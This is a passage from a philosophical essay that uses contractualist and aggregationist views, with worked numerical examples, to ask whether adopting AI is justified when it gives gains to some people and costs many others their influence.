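A full aggregationist would oppose adoption if each person lost 0.01, even though that loss is slight. If each person lost 0.005, the losses would total only 40 million, and she would support adoption. The break-even point is a loss of 0.00625 per person. Since nobody can measure a loss of influence that precisely, full aggregation gives no usable answer when the losses are this small.

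For a limited aggregationist, the outcome with eight billion people depends almost entirely on whether each person's loss reaches the threshold of 0.5. Losses of 0.5 each would total four billion, eighty times what the adopters gain, but losses of 0.49 would not count at all, even though they total nearly as much. Letting a claim's weight fall gradually towards the threshold, as Walen suggests, makes little difference, because the losers' claims would still prevail once each person lost about 0.55. Someone who compares claims pairwise would let each person lose anything up to 5.

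When the losses accumulate to 10 for each person, these views agree, because each loser has twice as much at stake as any adopter.

Taurek would give no weight to the fact that eight billion people lose influence. On his view, we should ask whether one adopter could permissibly take a gain of 5 if one other person lost 10 as a result. If she could, a bystander may help her do it, however many others also lose. People do permissibly benefit in ways that leave others worse off, for instance by taking a job that another applicant needed more, so his view might well permit adoption.

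Taurek was discussing people with no special obligations, though, and he thought differently about a rescue ship that islanders had bought together. A government is more like that ship. If nobody knew who would become an adopter, each person would have a 1 in 801 chance of gaining 5 and would otherwise lose 10, so everyone would refuse the gamble. But many people can already guess whether they will gain or lose, and Taurek thought such an agreement might then fail.

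### When everyone gets a turn

The losers' claims prevail in the accumulated case partly because the adopters gain only once. Suppose instead that AI spreads through 800 separate decisions. In each, a different ten million people gain 5 units and everyone else loses 0.01, so by the end all eight billion people have gained once.

A limited aggregationist who takes the decisions one at a time will approve all of them, because a loss of 0.01 never counts against a gain of 5. Someone who compares claims pairwise will also approve them all. But over the whole series each person gains 5 and loses about 8, so everyone ends up about 3 units worse off. A full aggregationist would have rejected each decision, because its losses total roughly 80 million and its gains only 50 million.

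This is a good reason to judge the principle that permits all these decisions, as Scanlon would, rather than each decision by itself. Everyone has a personal reason to reject a principle that makes her 3 units worse off, and nobody gains anything from it that could justify her loss. A limited aggregationist can say the same if she judges whole plans. But she then has to know roughly how many more decisions are coming, and a company that automates one department usually doesn't know that.

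### Losses that may never happen

With separate risks, each person expects to lose 3, which is less than an adopter gains. A contractualist who compares prospects pairwise would therefore permit adoption, even though it is almost certain that 400 million people, give or take 100,000, will lose 60 each. If we also add up claims, the result changes, because an expected loss of 3 is well above the threshold.

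The ex post views protect the losers too, but they would do so even if hardly anyone lost. Suppose each person's chance of losing 60 were one in a billion. About eight people would suffer the loss. An adopter's gain of 5 is too small to count against it, so ten million adopters would have to give up their gains to protect those eight. Fried warns about this kind of gridlock.

The shared risk is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because institutions might stop needing nearly everyone's work at about the same time. Each person's expected loss in this case is only 0.3, so the risk doesn't count under either standard version of limited aggregation, just as the danger to the New Yorkers didn't.

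Curran's reasoning about the distant future implies that protecting the eight billion would even be wrong, because no relevant claim opposes the adopters' claims. Francis avoids this result by using the full loss of 60 to decide whether a claim is relevant.

These verdicts depend heavily on the probability. If all eight billion would lose 60 together, the views start to oppose adoption at very different points:

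| View | Opposes adoption once the chance of the shared loss is above |
|---|---|
| Full aggregation, and Francis's view | 1 in 9,600 |
| Standard limited aggregation | About 1 in 120 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 in 12 |

Someone can therefore oppose adoption without settling the debate about aggregation if they put the chance at one in ten, but not if they put it at one in a thousand.

### Cures, profits and power

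So far, every adopter has gained the same amount, but a gain might be a cure, a profit or power over other people. Suppose one adopter gains a cure for a fatal illness, worth 100 units. This raises the threshold a loss must reach to count from 0.5 to 10. If the risks are separate, the eight billion expected losses of 3 then no longer count on the ex ante limited view, so the other adopters keep their profits because one adopter needed a cure.

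That is a bad reason to let them keep the profits. If a hospital can use AI to find the cure while other organisations keep people in charge, the patient's claim supports only the hospital's use of AI. Rethink Priorities suggests imagining that we have to justify a choice to a desperately poor person who may die because of it. Anyone who wants to slow AI down should be able to justify that to the patient, but an adopter can't use her illness to justify a profit that does nothing to cure her.

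Cures might also reach everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be in the interests of people now alive to launch AI advanced enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He points out that 170,000 people die every day without it and compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

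Bostrom's formula also allows the quality of life to change after the launch. He mostly considers improvements, but the formula can also account for a loss of influence. If powerlessness made every year after the launch half as good, the acceptable risk would still be about 94 percent, because 1,400 years at half the quality are worth far more than 40 ordinary ones.

The result is very different if a successful launch adds only 20 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the acceptable risk of death is about 33 percent. If the quality falls by half, people should refuse even a launch with no risk of death, because 60 years at half the quality are worth only 30, less than the 40 they would have without it. So anyone who thinks medical gains will make up for lost influence needs to be fairly confident that those gains will be enormous.

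People's interests can also conflict when the average person gains. Bostrom acknowledges that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied. Suppose a launch would add 20 years to every life but has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. A patient with one year left could expect 14.7 years, a gain of 13.7, but a young person with 60 years left could expect 56, a loss of 4.

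If we compare prospects pairwise, the patient has the stronger claim. But for a limited aggregationist, a loss of 4 is large enough to count against a gain of 13.7, so four young people would together outweigh one patient. This seems a better way to think about the launch than taking an average, because both the patient and the young person could object to a decision that went against them.

Power differs from cures and profits because one person's gain in power is often another person's loss. Suppose 4 of an adopter's 5 units come from being able to tell others what to do. It is doubtful that anyone has a claim to this, since the people under her would have to treat their own subordination as a reason to accept it. Without it, her claim falls to 1 and the threshold to 0.1. Each person's expected loss of 0.3 from the shared risk then counts even on the standard limited view.

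### Well-off adopters and imposed losses

If the adopters are already comfortable, some views would give less weight to their gains. In the example, two verdicts change when a unit of gain to an adopter counts for less than three-fifths as much as a unit of loss to a loser. With separate risks, an expected loss of 3 then outweighs an adopter's gain in a pairwise comparison. With a shared risk, an expected loss of 0.3 reaches the threshold for limited aggregation. A loss of 0.01 would become relevant only if an adopter's unit counted for no more than a fiftieth as much as a loser's.

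Priority for the badly off doesn't always count against AI, though. Bostrom finds that it favours launching sooner, because the people he expects to benefit most from an early launch are badly off now. Whether priority counts for or against AI therefore depends on who gains.

We might also give extra weight to losses that adopters impose. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) describes a popular kind of moral theory on which reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. On such a theory, it would be wrong to kill one person to save one other, but it might be acceptable to do so to save a million. If harms count for fifty times as much as benefits, even the slight losses are relevant, and the losses to the eight billion together outweigh the gains.

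But it isn't clear that AI adopters harm the people who lose influence. A company that uses AI to silence its critics plainly harms them, but one that simply stops hiring seems more like a customer who starts baking her own bread. The baker is worse off, but the customer never owed him her business. On this view, much of workers' current influence is a benefit they get because employers happen to need them, and employers are free to withdraw it.

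This comparison works for one company but less well for an economy. A baker who loses one customer can look for others, but if every employer withdraws at once, workers have nobody else to turn to, much as if someone had taken their influence away. A ban on AI is similarly ambiguous. If a patient dies because of the ban, one could say that it killed her or that it withheld a benefit from her.

Weighting harms far more heavily than benefits would also rule out too much. D'Alessandro points out that almost any action may cause some harm, so such theories can favour doing as little as possible. At fifty to one, they would probably have ruled out many useful inventions that put people out of work. A modest extra weight on harms is more plausible. It would still change the verdicts about separate and shared risks, but not the verdict about slight losses.

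### Young people looking for work

Some losses may be much more concentrated than a general decline in influence. Economists dispute how far AI has already reduced work for young people in the most exposed jobs. But suppose that, in addition to eight billion slight losses, three million young workers each lose 10 units because AI prevents them from ever starting a career.

| View | Case for adoption | Case against adoption | Who wins |
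|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 50 million | 30 million from the young workers and 80 million from everyone else | Losers |
| Limited aggregation | 50 million | 30 million from the young workers | Adopters |
| Pairwise comparison | 5 | 10 | Losers |

Only limited aggregationists would now support adoption, although their view is meant to be a compromise. They ignore the eight billion slight losses, as someone who compares claims pairwise would, but add up the adopters' gains, as a full aggregationist would. They too would oppose adoption if more than five million young workers lost this much. If each young worker lost more than 50, the adopters' gains would be too small to count, and one worker's loss would be enough to make limited aggregationists oppose adoption.

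This result means that we need to check that nobody suffers a large loss before using "small losses don't count" as an argument for adoption. It doesn't show that limited aggregation is wrong, since three million serious losses may be acceptable in exchange for ten million gains half as large.

Uncertainty about who loses also matters morally. Suppose the three million come from a group of 300 million young people, and nobody can predict which ones will miss out. Each then has a 1 percent chance of losing 10, or an expected loss of 0.1. That is below the threshold, so someone who judges by each person's prospects would ignore it. Even afterwards, statistics might show only that the group did worse than it would have without AI. An applicant who receives fifty rejections may never know whether she would otherwise have found a job, and an employer can truthfully say that no particular person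 lost one because of its software.

I don't think the adopters' case should depend on not knowing which young workers will miss out. Those workers will bear the whole loss whether or not anyone can identify them, and employers may know early which kinds of applicants they have stopped hiring.

### Contractualism inside AI systems

Most published work connecting contractualism with AI is about how AI systems should make decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes contractualism as a guide to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on suitable goals and values. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims and thinks telling a system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when many parties are involved. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*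 (2026) turns Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection into a method for social robots and chatbots.

None of this settles how people should share AI's gains, but if AI systems take over decisions that people used to make, it will matter which version of contractualism their designers have chosen. *Bounded Morality* (2026) represents contractualism with a formula that adds up each person's well-being over time, giving later well-being less weight, and ranks actions by the lowest total.

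This formula gives strange answers in the example. If the person with the lowest total is not an adopter, her slight loss of 0.01 rules out adoption, whatever the ten million others would gain. If she is the patient who needs a cure, the formula supports adoption however much everyone else loses, as long as nobody falls below her. Pairwise comparison gives the opposite answer on the slight loss, because it depends on how much each person would gain or lose as well as how badly off they are. Designers could therefore build two "contractualist" systems that give different answers in the simplest case in the table.

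A talk on algorithmic decisions, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, adopts the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends some randomness in such decisions. Between one adopter and one person with a slight loss, a lottery in proportion to their claims would give the second person a 1 in 501 chance of getting her way, while a limited aggregationist would give her none. Such a lottery makes sense for a system that hands out loans or hospital beds many times a day, but much less for a society that can decide only once whether to keep people in charge.

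### What adopters owe, and to whom

The example treats all the adopters and all the people who lose influence as strangers. If relevance depends partly on relationships, as Scanlon thinks, a small loss of influence could count in some decisions but not in others.

A government owes its citizens a say in how it governs them. If it wants to let an AI system decide who receives benefits, even a slight loss of citizens' control seems relevant, and the number of citizens affected should matter. A company that switches to a cheaper supplier owes no such say to people on another continent, so a similar loss to them might not count at all. Many AI adopters fall between these cases. For example, a social media company that has invited people to build their working lives on its platform has given them expectations that a stranger wouldn't have.

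Scanlon's contrast between freeing Jones and routine maintenance also suggests a way to distinguish between gains. A cure for a dying patient is like freeing Jones, and might release a government from a commitment to consult people first. Lower costs are more like maintenance, and can justify some disruption, but the government still has to consider how many people the disruption will affect. This distinction fits many people's reactions to AI better than a single threshold does. But we have to decide what people owe each other before we can say which losses count, and that is a large part of what was in dispute.

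Appealing to consent may not avoid the problem of aggregation. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) uses explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent as standards for judging how societies govern AI. Eight billion people haven't explicitly consented to lose influence. Using a chatbot doesn't show tacit consent, because a person who refuses to use one will lose just as much influence if everyone around her adopts it. Hypothetical consent then looks like the only practical standard, but whether people would consent depends on the alternative we imagine them comparing the proposal with.

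Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He contrasts his view with that of the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who thought a rule is justifiable only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule in that area. Under Gaus's test, an adopter who would do best without a rule could block every rule that protected other people's influence. On Scanlon's view, she has to take their reasons into account whether or not she cares about them, so she can't reject a rule just because she would do better without one.

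The comparison matters just as much for people who both gain and lose. As Francis notes, someone who expects to benefit more than she is harmed has no claim against receiving the benefit and harm together. Suppose AI gives each of the eight billion better medicine worth 12 units and costs each of them influence worth 10. Compared with a world without AI, everyone is 2 units better off and has no complaint. But if we could provide the same medicine without the loss of influence, each person is 10 units worse off than she could have been. Adopters who point to the medicine therefore have to show that it can't be provided without that loss.

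Adopters could share their gains with the people who lose. In the slight-loss case, adopters gain 50 million units and the others lose 80 million, so adopters can't make up the loss if each unit they give up is worth only one unit to the person who receives it. But money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If each unit were worth two to the person who received it, adopters could make up the whole loss by giving up 40 million units, and still keep 1 unit each. Nobody would then have a claim against adoption, as long as money can replace what people have lost. It can replace the bargaining power that workers used to earn a living, but it probably can't replace their standing as equals.

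Compensation is much less promising for the larger losses. With separate risks, the losses total 24 billion, so adopters would have to turn each of their units into 480 units for other people. Endörfer's farmer could presumably go to court if nobody paid him, but people who lose most of their influence may have no way to make anyone pay. Compensation can justify the risk only if they receive it, or gain secure control of it, while adopters still depend on their work and votes.
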